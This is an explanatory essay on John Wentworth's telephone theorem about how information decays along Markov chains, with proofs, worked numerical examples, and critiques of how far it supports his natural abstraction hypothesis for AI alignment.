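# Wentworth's Telephone Theorem: Information at a Distance and Natural Abstractions

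## The theorem and the ideas it uses

The telephone theorem describes how information fades as it passes through many noisy steps. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), published it on the forum LessWrong on 31 August 2021. It is named after the children's game in which players in a line whisper a message from one to the next, and the last player announces an often garbled version. The mathematics is short and mostly standard. Wentworth hoped to use it to explain why very different minds might end up with the same concepts of trees, cars and people.

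*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) begins with the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. A player who hears a word unclearly may be unable to tell "dish" from "fish" but can rule out nearly every other word, and a single message often leaves people with this kind of partial knowledge. Over a long line of players, small errors accumulate, and the last player knows almost nothing about the original wording unless nearly everyone passed it on nearly perfectly. The message's length might still get through, since players tend to turn a long message into another long message. Wentworth concludes that information becomes "roughly binary" over many steps, meaning that whatever the later players do not pass on almost intact is lost.

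### Measuring what a message still carries

Making that claim exact requires a measure of how much one message reveals about another. In information theory, this measure is mutual information, I(X;Y), the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X, the standard measure of uncertainty, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after learning Y.

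A listener who knows that the word was "dish" or "fish", and thinks the two equally likely, has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. If she then hears a whisper that leaves her 80% sure of one of them, whichever it is, her remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, so the whisper has given her about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is never negative and equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which credit the definition to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

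In the game, each player hears only her neighbour. The mathematical counterpart is a Markov chain, a sequence of variables M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it:

P(Mₙ₊₁ | M₀, …, Mₙ) = P(Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ).

Here M₀ is the original message and Mₙ is the message after n whispers. If the fifth player could ask the first what she had said, the messages would no longer form a Markov chain and the theorem would not apply.

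Along a Markov chain, information about the start can shrink or hold steady but never grow. This rule is the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). Notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) prove it in a few lines. Everything in Mₙ₊₁ that bears on M₀ came through Mₙ, so someone who has both knows no more about M₀ than someone who has only Mₙ. Someone who has only Mₙ₊₁ knows at most as much as someone who has both, and therefore at most as much as someone who has only Mₙ. In the dish-or-fish case, suppose the listener repeats the word she thinks she heard, and the next player also mishears it 20% of the time. The new word matches the original with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (the second term covers two errors that cancel), and the information falls from 0.28 bits to about 0.10.

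The last concept is the sufficient statistic, a summary g(Y) that predicts X as well as all of Y does, so that I(X;g(Y)) = I(X;Y). Suppose somebody picks one of two coins with different known biases, tosses it a hundred times and writes down the results. The number of heads is as good as the full record for guessing which coin it was, because the order of heads and tails adds no information.

According to the theorem, any information about M₀ that remains far enough along the chain must be contained in a quantity that neighbouring messages share almost exactly. Wentworth calls this link a deterministic constraint, an equation f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) that holds with probability 1. For instance, the length of the original message survives perfectly only if every player passes on a message of the same length, in which case f and g both count words. The shared quantity must also be a sufficient statistic,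 meaning that f(Mₙ) contains all the information Mₙ still carries about M₀. That information may fall to zero, and the equation need hold exactly only in the limit of a long chain. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's programme by other researchers, later supplied a formal proof.

### Physics as a game of telephone

Wentworth wanted to model the whole physical world this way, and he justified this by locality. As he explained in episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI alignment research, things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time, and they affect anything further off through whatever lies between. Even starlight crosses light years of nearly empty space before it reaches the eye, and something at any point on the way could have dimmed or blocked it.

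A causal model can represent the low-level physics of the universe as a graph, with a node for each variable (such as the state of a small patch of space at one moment) and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. If the graph is cut in two, the variables whose influence crosses the cut form a Markov blanket, which means that, given their values, everything on one side is independent of everything on the other. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes and later opens. While the box is closed, the inside can affect the outside only through the walls, so the blanket consists of the walls together with the state of the box at closing and at opening. A cut can be drawn anywhere, but a set of variables is a blanket only if it covers every channel between the two sides.

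An object can be surrounded by one blanket, then a larger one around that, and so on outwards. Each blanket screens off its inside from its outside, so the blankets form a Markov chain and each can be treated as one whispered message. On AXRP, Wentworth described them as nested spheres in spacetime, though they can have any shape. "Far away" then means "many blankets out". When the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the spheres could be packed tightly or loosely, Wentworth agreed that the theorem is only about limits, not distance as such.

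The information that survives at a distance also depends on the direction one takes. Filan imagined a house with one antenna that beams out *The Simpsons* and another that beams out the heart rates of the people inside. Blankets that follow the first beam preserve the cartoon, while blankets that follow the second preserve the heart rates.

The post's first physical example is a toaster whose temperature someone tries to measure from the air some distance away. The toaster's temperature is M₀, and each layer of air in between is a message. Air further out is cooler, but if each layer were cooler than the last by an exactly predictable amount, one could add the differences back and lose no information. A deterministic constraint needs two functions, f and g, because a quantity can change form between layers in this way and still be passed on completely. Small unpredictable air currents do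 destroy information, and the loss accumulates. Wentworth does not identify a quantity that real air would pass on exactly, and the temperature at one spot in each layer is a poor candidate.

A box of gas fills that gap. Here the layers follow one another in time, and each blanket is a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. In the similar case of balls on a billiard table, Wentworth estimates that each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction, and thirty doublings multiply an error about a billionfold. The gas molecules also collide chaotically, which amplifies the small uncertainty from quantum physics until an early snapshot is useless for predicting where any particular molecule will be. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot. These are the deterministic constraints, and Wentworth would add any others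 that were discovered. They are equivalent to the temperature, density and pressure used in thermodynamics. On this account, a physicist who describes the gas with three numbers, and ignores the positions and velocities of perhaps 10²³ molecules, keeps exactly the information that can matter later.

The argument depends on the initial uncertainty. If the molecules obeyed deterministic and reversible laws, each snapshot would determine all the others and no information would disappear. Filan raised a version of this point. Wentworth replied that measuring instruments have limited precision, and that a person has far too few atoms to encode the state of everything else in the universe. That seems right about people, but it shifts the question from what information the gas retains to what an observer can learn from it.

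### Why Wentworth wanted the result

With the gas, the information that lasts coincides with concepts that scientists already use. Wentworth suspects that this is typical. His natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world allows small high-level summaries and that many kinds of mind learn the same ones. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the post that opened his project that April, divides it into three parts:

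- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold all the information relevant far away. A gear contains a vast number of jittering atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox one needs only its angle of rotation.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** minds built in very different ways come to learn these summaries, or nearly these, and reason with them.

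Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one. One reason for optimism he gave on AXRP is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count, a learner who considered every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images equally plausible would need about 2^1,000,000 images. Babies must therefore start with some idea of which categories words are likely to refer to. Natural abstractions would explain where that idea comes from, but an inborn bias peculiar to humans would explain it equally well.

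The link to AI alignment is that people care about trees, cars and each other, and hardly at all about quantum fields. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that an AI cannot learn such values without some way to specify what the human concept "tree" corresponds to, in the world or in the AI's own model of it. A closely related problem, which alignment researchers call ontology identification, is to find what inside an AI's model of the world corresponds to the concepts humans use.

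The standard example comes from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), which asks how one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose this goal because diamond seems to have a crisp definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four others). Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains what could go wrong if the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and the AI's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Later the evidence favours nuclear physics, and an accurate model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects of type 6. A person would say that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. The goal as written doesn't include this translation, so it gives every outcome in the new model the same score. *Ontological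 Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already raised the same problem for an agent that values temperature and then adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, "carbon" would have roughly the same summary in the old model, the new one and the programmers' minds, so the programmers could look for that summary.

To test the hypothesis, Wentworth planned to simulate realistic systems in detail, compute which information reached distant parts of them, and check whether it was low-dimensional and whether people would recognise it. He would then train AI models on the same systems and search the models for the same information. He hoped to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that could find and report them in any environment. He set aside at least six months for the work, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund,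 a grant-maker.

Relating the patches of wood at one end of a chair to those at the other requires a joint probability distribution over all of them, and the obstacle was its size. With a hundred patches and ten possible states for each, a full table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Computing the distribution by brute force means evaluating integrals over huge numbers of noise variables, which is intractable in general. Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems and tried to extend it with local approximations, but the attempt failed because chaos depends on a system's large-scale behaviour, which can't be determined from any small region.

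His September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* recounts how the theorem came out of this failure. He had already worked out that only deterministic constraints conserve information perfectly, but had dropped the idea because he needed results about probabilistic systems. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realized that mutual information decreases from each blanket to the next and must eventually level off. The condition for levelling off was the same deterministic condition he had dropped. He published the result as *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints* and later added the nickname to the front of the title.

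In the update, Wentworth calls the theorem his most exciting result of the six months, largely for practical reasons. Finding a constraint means solving for the functions f and g, which can be hard but is much easier than integrating over every noise variable. The functions also compactly store what one region reveals about another, without the full table. Statistical mechanics already used conserved quantities like this to describe systems that settle down over time. With the theorem, Wentworth could look for them in any direction along which he could draw a sequence of blankets.

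## The proof and what survives in the limit

Wentworth's proof has two parts. The first shows that the losses along a chain must eventually become negligible. The second works out what two neighbouring messages must share if the step between them loses nothing. Because the first part shows only that losses become negligible, while the second assumes they are zero, a full proof has to connect the two cases.

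### Why the losses shrink

By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows. Since it cannot fall below zero either, it must approach some limit, I∞. *The Telephone Theorem* adds the condition that the chain starts with a finite amount of information. (A perfect copy of a real number, with all its decimals, would carry infinitely many bits.)

The losses after the first whisper add up to I(M₀;M₁) − I∞, which is at most I(M₀;M₁). If the first whisper carries 10 bits, then at most 1,000 later steps can lose 0.01 bits or more, however long the line is. We can't tell from this argument where in the line those steps fall.

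### When a step loses nothing

For the second part, call the original message X and let M₁ and M₂ be any two neighbouring messages, so that X → M₁ → M₂ is a Markov chain. Someone who knows M₁ learns nothing more about X from M₂. If the step has lost no information about X, the reverse also holds, and someone who knows M₂ learns nothing more about X from M₁. One can therefore write the joint distribution in two ways:

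P[X, M₁, M₂] = P[X|M₁] P[M₁, M₂] = P[X|M₂] P[M₁, M₂].

Dividing by P[M₁, M₂] gives P[X|M₁] = P[X|M₂] for every pair of messages that can occur together. Let f₁ map each value of M₁ to the distribution of X given that value, and let f₂ do the same for M₂. Then f₁(M₁) = f₂(M₂) with probability 1, which is the deterministic constraint. This shared value carries everything the messages reveal about X, because knowing the distribution of X given M₁ is as useful for predicting X as knowing M₁ itself. Conversely, if two messages satisfy such an equation, and X depends on them only through the quantity they share, both give the same distribution for X.

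A step conserves information perfectly only if the next player never confuses two messages that differ in what they imply about the original, X. Suppose that "dish" and "fish" can both become "fish" at the next whisper. The distribution of X given either word from the first player must then equal the distribution given that the second player said "fish", so the two words must already have had the same implications for X.

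A random walk on the corners of a square meets the condition. *Standardness of monotonic Markov filtrations* (2015), a paper in probability theory, describes a walker who starts at a random corner and at each step moves to one of the two adjacent corners with equal probability. If the corners have coordinates (±1, ±1), each step reverses the sign of one coordinate. Neither coordinate alone reveals anything about its own value at the next step, but the product of the two changes sign every time. Of the 2 bits needed to specify the starting corner, the first step destroys one, and the other (which diagonal the walker started on) is never lost. The condition holds with f as the product of the coordinates and g as minus the product.

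The example also shows that f need not look like a probability distribution. Any quantity that one can convert into the distribution of X and back will work, so f could be a sign, a word count or an energy.

### Closing the gap

Leon Lang pointed out in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* that its appendix treats the information as if it stopped falling at some point, though it may keep falling ever more slowly. *Natural Abstractions*, which Lang wrote with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, includes Chan's proof of a version of the theorem that covers this case.

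The theorem in this form applies to any Markov chain whose variables are discrete or have probability densities. It defines fₙ(Mₙ) as P(M₀|Mₙ), the distribution of the original message given the nth one. This is a minimal sufficient statistic, so one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. As n grows, fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to a random variable f∞, which means that for any positive tolerance, the probability that the two differ by more than that tolerance falls to zero.

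The key step is an exact formula for the loss between one message and the next:

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ,Mₙ₊₁) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁).

The first equality holds because Mₙ₊₁ adds nothing about M₀ once Mₙ is known. The last expression is a conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that Mₙ would add about M₀ once Mₙ₊₁ is known. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P(M₀|Mₙ) from P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁), which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they coincide. So if a step loses little information, the two neighbouring players have nearly the same beliefs about the original message. By a standard inequality, if the step loses 0.01 bits, their probabilities for any given event differ by less than 0.06 on average.

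Chan compares player n with every later player n + k, not just the next one, because many tiny changes between neighbours can add up to a large drift. The same formula holds for each pair. Once I(M₀;Mₙ) is within ε of its limit, the total loss between the two players is at most ε for every k, which limits how far the beliefs can drift.

The three authors were unsure whether the beliefs also converge almost surely, which is stronger than converging in probability. Convergence in probability allows the beliefs in a single game to keep jumping away from the limit forever, as long as the jumps become rarer. Almost-sure convergence rules this out, because it requires the beliefs in any one game to settle down with probability 1.

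It does hold, and the proof needs only a classical result, Lévy's downward theorem. Fix some event about M₀, such as "the original word was *dish*". Discard the first n messages and ask how probable the event is given all the rest, Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁ and so on. As n grows, this probability rests on less and less information, and Lévy's theorem guarantees that it converges almost surely. But the messages after Mₙ depend on M₀ only through Mₙ, so by the Markov property

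P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁, Mₙ₊₂, …).

The left side, fₙ(Mₙ), must therefore also converge almost surely. A lemma in *Standardness of monotonic Markov filtrations* extends the result from single events to the whole distribution, under a technical condition that holds whenever there are finitely many possible messages. This proof doesn't use mutual information, so it doesn't require the initial mutual information to be finite.

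Lévy's theorem also identifies the limit as the distribution of M₀ given the tail of the chain, which is whatever one could still work out from the later messages after discarding any finite number of early ones. Mathematicians who study random walks knew of this quantity long before 2021. *Furstenberg entropy spectra of stationary actions of semisimple Lie groups* (2023), following work from 1985, analyses the information that a chain's first state shares with its tail, and lists the steady decline of I(M₁;Mₙ) as a known fact.

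### Three chains with numbers

The calculations in these examples are the author's own, except that Wentworth devised the string example and derived its noise formula.

**(a) A noisy bit.** The original message is a fair bit, and each player flips the bit it receives with probability 0.1. After n steps the bit is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. It carries 0.53 bits of information about the original after one step, 0.32 after two and about 0.008 after ten, and this amount approaches zero as n grows.

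The loss formula can be checked on the second step. The first player is 90% sure of the original value and the second is 82% sure. The divergence between their beliefs is 0.04 bits when they favour the same value, which happens nine times in ten, and 1.79 bits when they favour opposite values. The weighted average is 0.21 bits, which matches the fall in information from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

This kind of decay is typical of chains whose rules stay the same from step to step. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2013), a paper on how much the present state of a lineage can reveal about its past, cites a convergence theorem for such chains. If every state can eventually lead to every other, and the chain is not periodic like the walk on the square, information about the past falls to zero exponentially fast.

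If we add a second fair bit that every player copies perfectly, states where this bit is 0 can never lead to states where it is 1, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. The total information falls from 1.53 bits towards 1, and only the second bit survives. This is the pattern Wentworth's game of telephone suggests.

**(b) Copies of a string.** Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. She cuts two more to match each of those, throws the old ones away, and keeps going, so layer n contains 2ⁿ strings. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

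Information about the original length lasts forever in the average length of each layer, even though no string is an exact copy of its parent. The two errors in the first layer partly cancel, leaving the average with an error variance of σ²/2. The second layer has four errors and adds σ²/4, the third adds σ²/8, and so on. After n layers the total is σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ². A very late layer, taken as a whole, is therefore as informative as a single measurement of the original length with error variance σ².

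Suppose the prior on the original length is a normal distribution with standard deviation 2σ. The first layer then carries ½ log₂ 9, or 1.58 bits, of information about the length. Over later layers, this information falls towards a limit of ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits. If each layer had only one copy, the error variance after n layers would be nσ², leaving 0.24 bits after ten layers and none in the limit.

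**(c) A bit whose noise fades.** The original is again a fair bit, but the player at step n flips the bit with probability 2^−(n+2), which falls from 1/8 at the first step to 1/4096 at the tenth. Every step can introduce an error, but the expected number of errors over the infinite chain is only 1/4, so the bit almost surely stops changing at some point. Its final value matches the original with probability 0.79, so about 0.26 bits of information survive.

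### "Perfectly conserved or completely lost"

Wentworth's September 2021 project update summarised the theorem by saying that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". This is true of the second bit in (a) but not of the strings or the fading noise, because every step in those chains loses some information and a positive amount still survives.

In the string example, the gap between the averages of layers n and n + 1 is normally distributed with standard deviation σ/√(2ⁿ⁺¹). The standard deviation is about σ/45 between layers 10 and 11 and keeps shrinking, but the probability that the two averages are exactly equal is zero at every step. Other choices of f and g don't help, because any set of lengths in one layer could be followed by any set in the next. Only constant functions satisfy an exact equation, and they carry no information.

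The original post covers this under the heading "The Big Loophole", where Wentworth introduces the strings. *Natural Abstractions* warns that people who know the theorem from summaries are likely to miss the loophole. A more accurate slogan would be that if any information survives in the limit, late steps conserve nearly all of what remains. Early noise can permanently destroy part of the information, so the surviving amount can be any fraction of the original, such as the 0.26 bits in (c). If nothing survives in the limit, late steps can still destroy a large share of the little that is left. For example, the noisy bit in (a) loses more than a third of its remaining information at every step.

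The approximate constraint in Wentworth's loophole must improve fast enough, a condition he leaves out. He requires only that it improve at every step and become perfect in the limit. Suppose the player at step n gets the bit wrong with probability 1/(n+3), giving error rates of 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. The probability that neighbouring bits agree rises to 1, but errors keep occurring. After ten steps the bit carries about 0.001 bits of information about the original, and in the limit it carries none. For a chain of noisy bits like these, with error rates below one half, information survives exactly when the error rates have a finite sum.

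| Bits about the original | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Error rate 0.1 at every step | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0 |
| (b) Strings, two copies of each | 1.585 | 1.331 | 1.179 | 1.162 | 1.161 |
| (c) Error rate 2^−(n+2) | 0.456 | 0.338 | 0.265 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Error rate 1/(n+3) | 0.189 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |

An example from *Standardness of monotonic Markov filtrations* has a similar threshold and can be retold as a game with a jar of marbles. The jar starts with a random number of marbles, drawn from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), and each player adds another Poisson-distributed number. If the expected additions have an infinite total, the number in the jar eventually carries no information about the original count. If the total is finite, the jar stops filling and some information remains.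 Suppose the jar starts with an average of 10 marbles and the players add an average of 10 over the whole game. Each marble in the final jar then has an even chance of being an original. Before looking in the jar, someone should estimate that the game began with 10 marbles, give or take 3.2. If she then finds 24, she should change her estimate to 12, give or take 2.4.

### Is averaging the only way?

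The strings led Wentworth to suspect that whenever a constraint holds only in the limit, it does so because many independent errors average out, as in the central limit theorem. Taken literally, this conjecture is false. In (c), each message is a single bit with no copies to average over, and the constraint becomes exact because the noise dies away.

A defender could reply that (c) is artificial, since somebody has to turn the noise down, while real noise tends to stay at roughly the same level. A narrower conjecture along these lines has good support. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) considers a chain of relays in which every transmission picks up Gaussian noise of fixed strength and every relay has limited average power. The paper proves that information about the original message eventually disappears, however the relays process what they receive before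 sending it on. This result doesn't apply to the strings because their number doubles with each layer, which amounts to unlimited power. So perhaps, where noise never fades, information can last only if it spreads over more and more carriers or if the noise leaves it entirely untouched.

Even then, averaging would be only one way to use the extra carriers. Players could write a bit on a growing number of slips of paper and take a majority vote at each step. With nine slips and an error rate of 0.1 on each, the vote is wrong less than once in a thousand times. A vote count is at least closely related to an average. But many error-correcting codes use parity checks, which record whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and these are much harder to describe as averages.

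Fading noise also occurs in nature. The gas streaming away from a star thins out roughly with the square of the distance, so an outgoing photon is less likely to be absorbed in each successive shell of equal thickness. Suppose the photon's polarisation encodes one bit, and the nth shell absorbs it with probability 1/(n+1)². The chance that it gets through every shell is then exactly one half. On average half a bit survives, and it is carried by a single photon rather than by an average over many particles.

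## Does the theorem show that everyday concepts are natural?

In his comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Leon Lang pointed out the gap in the original proof and also asked whether the theorem has much content. Under the heading "Uncharitable Summary", he reduced it to two statements: first, that to predict M₀ from Mₙ it is enough to keep P(M₀|Mₙ), and second, that late in the chain this distribution hardly changes from one message to the next. Lang called the first a tautology, since P(M₀|Mₙ) is all the information Mₙ contains about M₀. The second means that a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking at the same rate. He still found the proof non-trivial.

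Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted to make the stronger claim that one can replace P(M₀|Mₙ) with a quantity like the pressure of a gas or the length of a message. In those examples somebody already knew which quantity to look for, but Lang had no idea how to find one in an unfamiliar system. The theorem guarantees that neighbouring messages nearly share some function, but that function may be too complicated for anyone to write down or recognise.

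Lang also noticed that the theorem fixes the thing predicted, M₀, and varies only how far away the evidence is. People use concepts in the opposite direction, as when they look at a nearby gear and predict many different things farther away. He doubted that the theorem allows them to ignore any details of the gear.

Reversing the chain answers part of this worry. To predict Mₙ from M₀, one needs only P(Mₙ|M₀), and

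P(Mₙ₊₁|M₀) = Σₘ P(Mₙ₊₁|Mₙ = m) P(Mₙ = m|M₀).

An observer who can predict layer n as well as possible can therefore predict layer n + 1 as well as possible without looking at the gear again, so the summary needed along a single chain never grows. But an observer who cares about several directions needs a summary for each, as with Filan's two antennas, and together these could include every detail. In February 2022, Wentworth tried to remove this dependence on direction by replacing the chain with a resampling process, which repeatedly erases a single variable and redraws it at random from its distribution given all the others. Information that many variables share survives because the other variables restore it each time, and this yields one summary for all directions.

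Getting from the theorem to "gear" or "tree" takes more than the mathematics of the previous section. A reasonable reconstruction of the argument has four premises:

1. Most information about a thing disappears before it reaches distant parts of the world.
2. The information that survives fits into a small summary.
3. The summary that survives in the infinite limit is close to the one that matters at ordinary distances.
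4. The summary is the same whichever variables one uses to describe the world.

If all four are true, each gear has a small summary that anyone predicting its distant effects would need, and the everyday concept plausibly refers to that summary. This still leaves open whether different minds would in fact learn the summary.

### Premise 1: most information disappears

The theorem also holds for chains that lose nothing. If every player repeats the message perfectly, f and g can be the entire message, and all the information survives in the limit. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner therefore list the loss of most information as a separate claim. By their account, Wentworth thinks most information is lost because physical interactions are local, most transmission is noisy, and chaos quickly amplifies the noise.

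The information loss in a gas has to come from quantum noise or an observer's limited precision. Chaos alone is not enough, because a closed classical gas evolves reversibly.

Limited precision makes prediction hard. Suppose an observer records every position and velocity to 30 binary digits, and each collision doubles the errors, as on Wentworth's billiard table. After 30 collisions, which take a molecule of air a few billionths of a second, the record is useless for predicting individual molecules. Each extra binary digit extends the prediction by one collision.

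However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to such records, because imprecise snapshots generally don't form a Markov chain. An earlier snapshot can add information that the latest one lacks, and later snapshots can reveal more about the start than earlier ones did. If someone reversed every molecule's velocity, the gas would retrace its path, and even a blurred snapshot would eventually show where the molecules had begun. To get a Markov chain that loses information, one has to track the exact state and let some randomness affect it.

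Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, gives a version of the premise that avoids this difficulty. He imagines a box of classical gas with numbered particles, and asks for the velocity of particle #57 after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state precisely enough and had enough computing power could calculate it. Everyone else's best prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of molecular speeds in a gas with a given average energy.

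Soares argues that there is nothing useful between knowing the gas's energy and simulating the whole box. A cleverer physicist will not discover a "double-energy" that improves the prediction a little, so even a superintelligence would have to use energy or something equivalent unless it could simulate the box. This supports premise 1 as a claim about what realistic observers can use, even if an omniscient observer would find that the gas had lost no information. It is less clear that trees and windows resemble energy in this respect, since the laws of physics do not conserve them.

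### Premise 2: the summary is small

Wentworth once thought he had nearly established this premise. In his post on resampling, he wrote that the existence of summaries "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" was "now basically proven" if his proofs held up, but added that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension. *Natural Abstractions* points out that the claim has no content without low dimension. A chain that perfectly copies the positions of 10²³ molecules satisfies the telephone theorem, but its summary is as large as the system.

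Wentworth conceded the point in his reply to the three critics. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had relied on intuitions from physics when he treated deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice. In hindsight, he thought this was "arguably not true in general at all".

The summary of the gas is small, at only three numbers. The antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* is a harder case, because an episode takes perhaps a billion bits and the beam carries all of them. That is still tiny compared with the state of a house with some 10³⁰ atoms, so Wentworth's wording covers the antenna too. But nobody has a concept that large, so the premise supports "gear" and "tree" only if the summary is small enough for a mind to hold, which is a much stronger requirement than being smaller than the system.

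Counting the numbers in a summary is also a poor measure of its size, because a single number can encode any list of numbers. For example, alternating the digits of 0.123… and 0.456… merges them into 0.142536…. A useful definition of dimension must therefore limit the precision of the numbers or require the summary to vary smoothly with the system.

The mathematics defines all the surviving information together, so even a small summary is not divided into concepts. If a gear's rotation speed and temperature both survive at a distance, so does any mixture of them, such as three times the speed plus half the temperature. People have words for speed and temperature but not for the mixture. *Natural Abstractions* lists the lack of any result about separate concepts as one of the main gaps in the theory.

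### The attempt to add exponential families

Wentworth hoped that a second theorem would show what form the details of a system take once one knows the summary. It generalises the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result about when a short summary can replace a long list of data. For example, to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a thousand measurements, one needs only the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. The classical theorem states that, under certain technical conditions, a summary can stay the same size as independent measurements accumulate only if their distribution has the form

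P(x|θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here x is one measurement and θ stands for the unknown parameters. The features g(x) are the quantities to add up (x and x² for the normal distribution), f(θ) gives their weights, h(x) does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Distributions of this form are called exponential families, and they include the standard distributions of statistical mechanics. A computer can store such a distribution as a short list of features and weights.

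Wentworth's version allows the variables to interact, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise all the information the system contains about θ, and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, then fewer than k²D variables can depart from the exponential form. With D = 3 and k = 6, there are fewer than 108 exceptions, which is negligible in a box of gas. Lang wrote a formal proof, but a few technical conditions are not yet settled.

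This theorem cannot establish premise 2, because it assumes that a small summary exists. Soares thought this was close to assuming the conclusion. He pointed out that the information linking distant parts of a system can be small even when the summary of the data needed to estimate it is not. A textbook example is a set of measurements of one unknown length whose errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The measurements are linked only by that length, which is a single number, but any smooth summary shorter than the full list loses information about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had not paid enough attention to it.

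Wentworth's *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) makes two partial arguments that natural abstractions should lead to exponential families. The first starts from the telephone theorem. Each player's beliefs about the original message are a weighted average of the beliefs the previous player in the chain might have had, and averaging tends to raise entropy. Over a long chain, beliefs should therefore approach the highest-entropy distribution compatible with whatever the chain conserves, and such distributions have the exponential form. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, though it worked in his computer checks on small systems. The argument also treats distance as one-dimensional, so it can't show that the features are sums over small local patches, as they are in statistical mechanics.

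Wentworth's other argument applies the generalised theorem to the resampling process. It requires the conserved information to be low-dimensional and variables to keep interacting only with their neighbours once that information is known. His proof of the second condition turned out to be wrong. *Natural Abstractions* reports that by March 2023 he put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%.

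### Premise 3: the limit describes ordinary distances

*Natural Abstractions* argues that most interesting concepts belong to finite distances, and gives a gear's rotation as an example. The rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it before it reaches another galaxy, and it will certainly not matter at the heat death of the universe. If all information about the gear disappears in the limit, the limiting summary is blank and leaves out the concept the theorem was meant to explain.

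Soares had a related worry, that the resampling account of the concept "window" is circular. On that account, the concept is roughly whatever one could still infer about a window from all the others after forgetting everything about that one. Soares objected that this requires already knowing which objects are windows. When he asked for the mathematics, Wentworth offered a theorem about an infinite collection of variables. According to the theorem, once one knows everything that resampling conserves, any finite amount of information about the system becomes independent of variables far enough along a sequence.

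Soares found a counterexample in which the sequence repeated one variable forever, and Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different. The theorem therefore needs infinitely many different variables, and Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows. Soares also built an infinite system in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen.

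These counterexamples concern the resampling theorem of 2022, where the order of limits matters. In an example from Wentworth's own post, N people measure a stick, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. The resampling process redraws the stick's length given the measurements, then redraws the measurements given the new length, and repeats. Each round shifts the average measurement by about σ√(2/N), so with 100 measurements the average has typically drifted by σ after 50 rounds. For any finite N, the average eventually carries no information about its starting value. With infinitely many measurements it never moves, so it would be perfectly conserved under a theorem about the infinite case.

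Soares later made the same criticism of the telephone theorem, but it is too strong there. The previous section's limit on the number of steps that lose a lot of information also holds for finite chains. In general form (the author's own derivation), for any ε above zero, at most I(M₀;M₁)/ε of the steps after M₁ can each lose more than ε bits. But many smaller losses can still add up. If the first player's message carries 10 bits, a thousand steps that lose 0.01 bits each will destroy them all, even though each message keeps nearly all the information in the one before it.

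Counting doublings of distance is more informative than counting individual steps. Blankets 10 cm from the gear, then 20 cm, 40 cm and so on still form a Markov chain, and the Andromeda galaxy is about 78 doublings away. Suppose the nearest blanket reveals the gear's speed to one part in a thousand, or about 10 bits. At most 20 doublings can lose half a bit or more, so the information hardly changes over each of the other 58 or more. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for concepts on plateaus like these.

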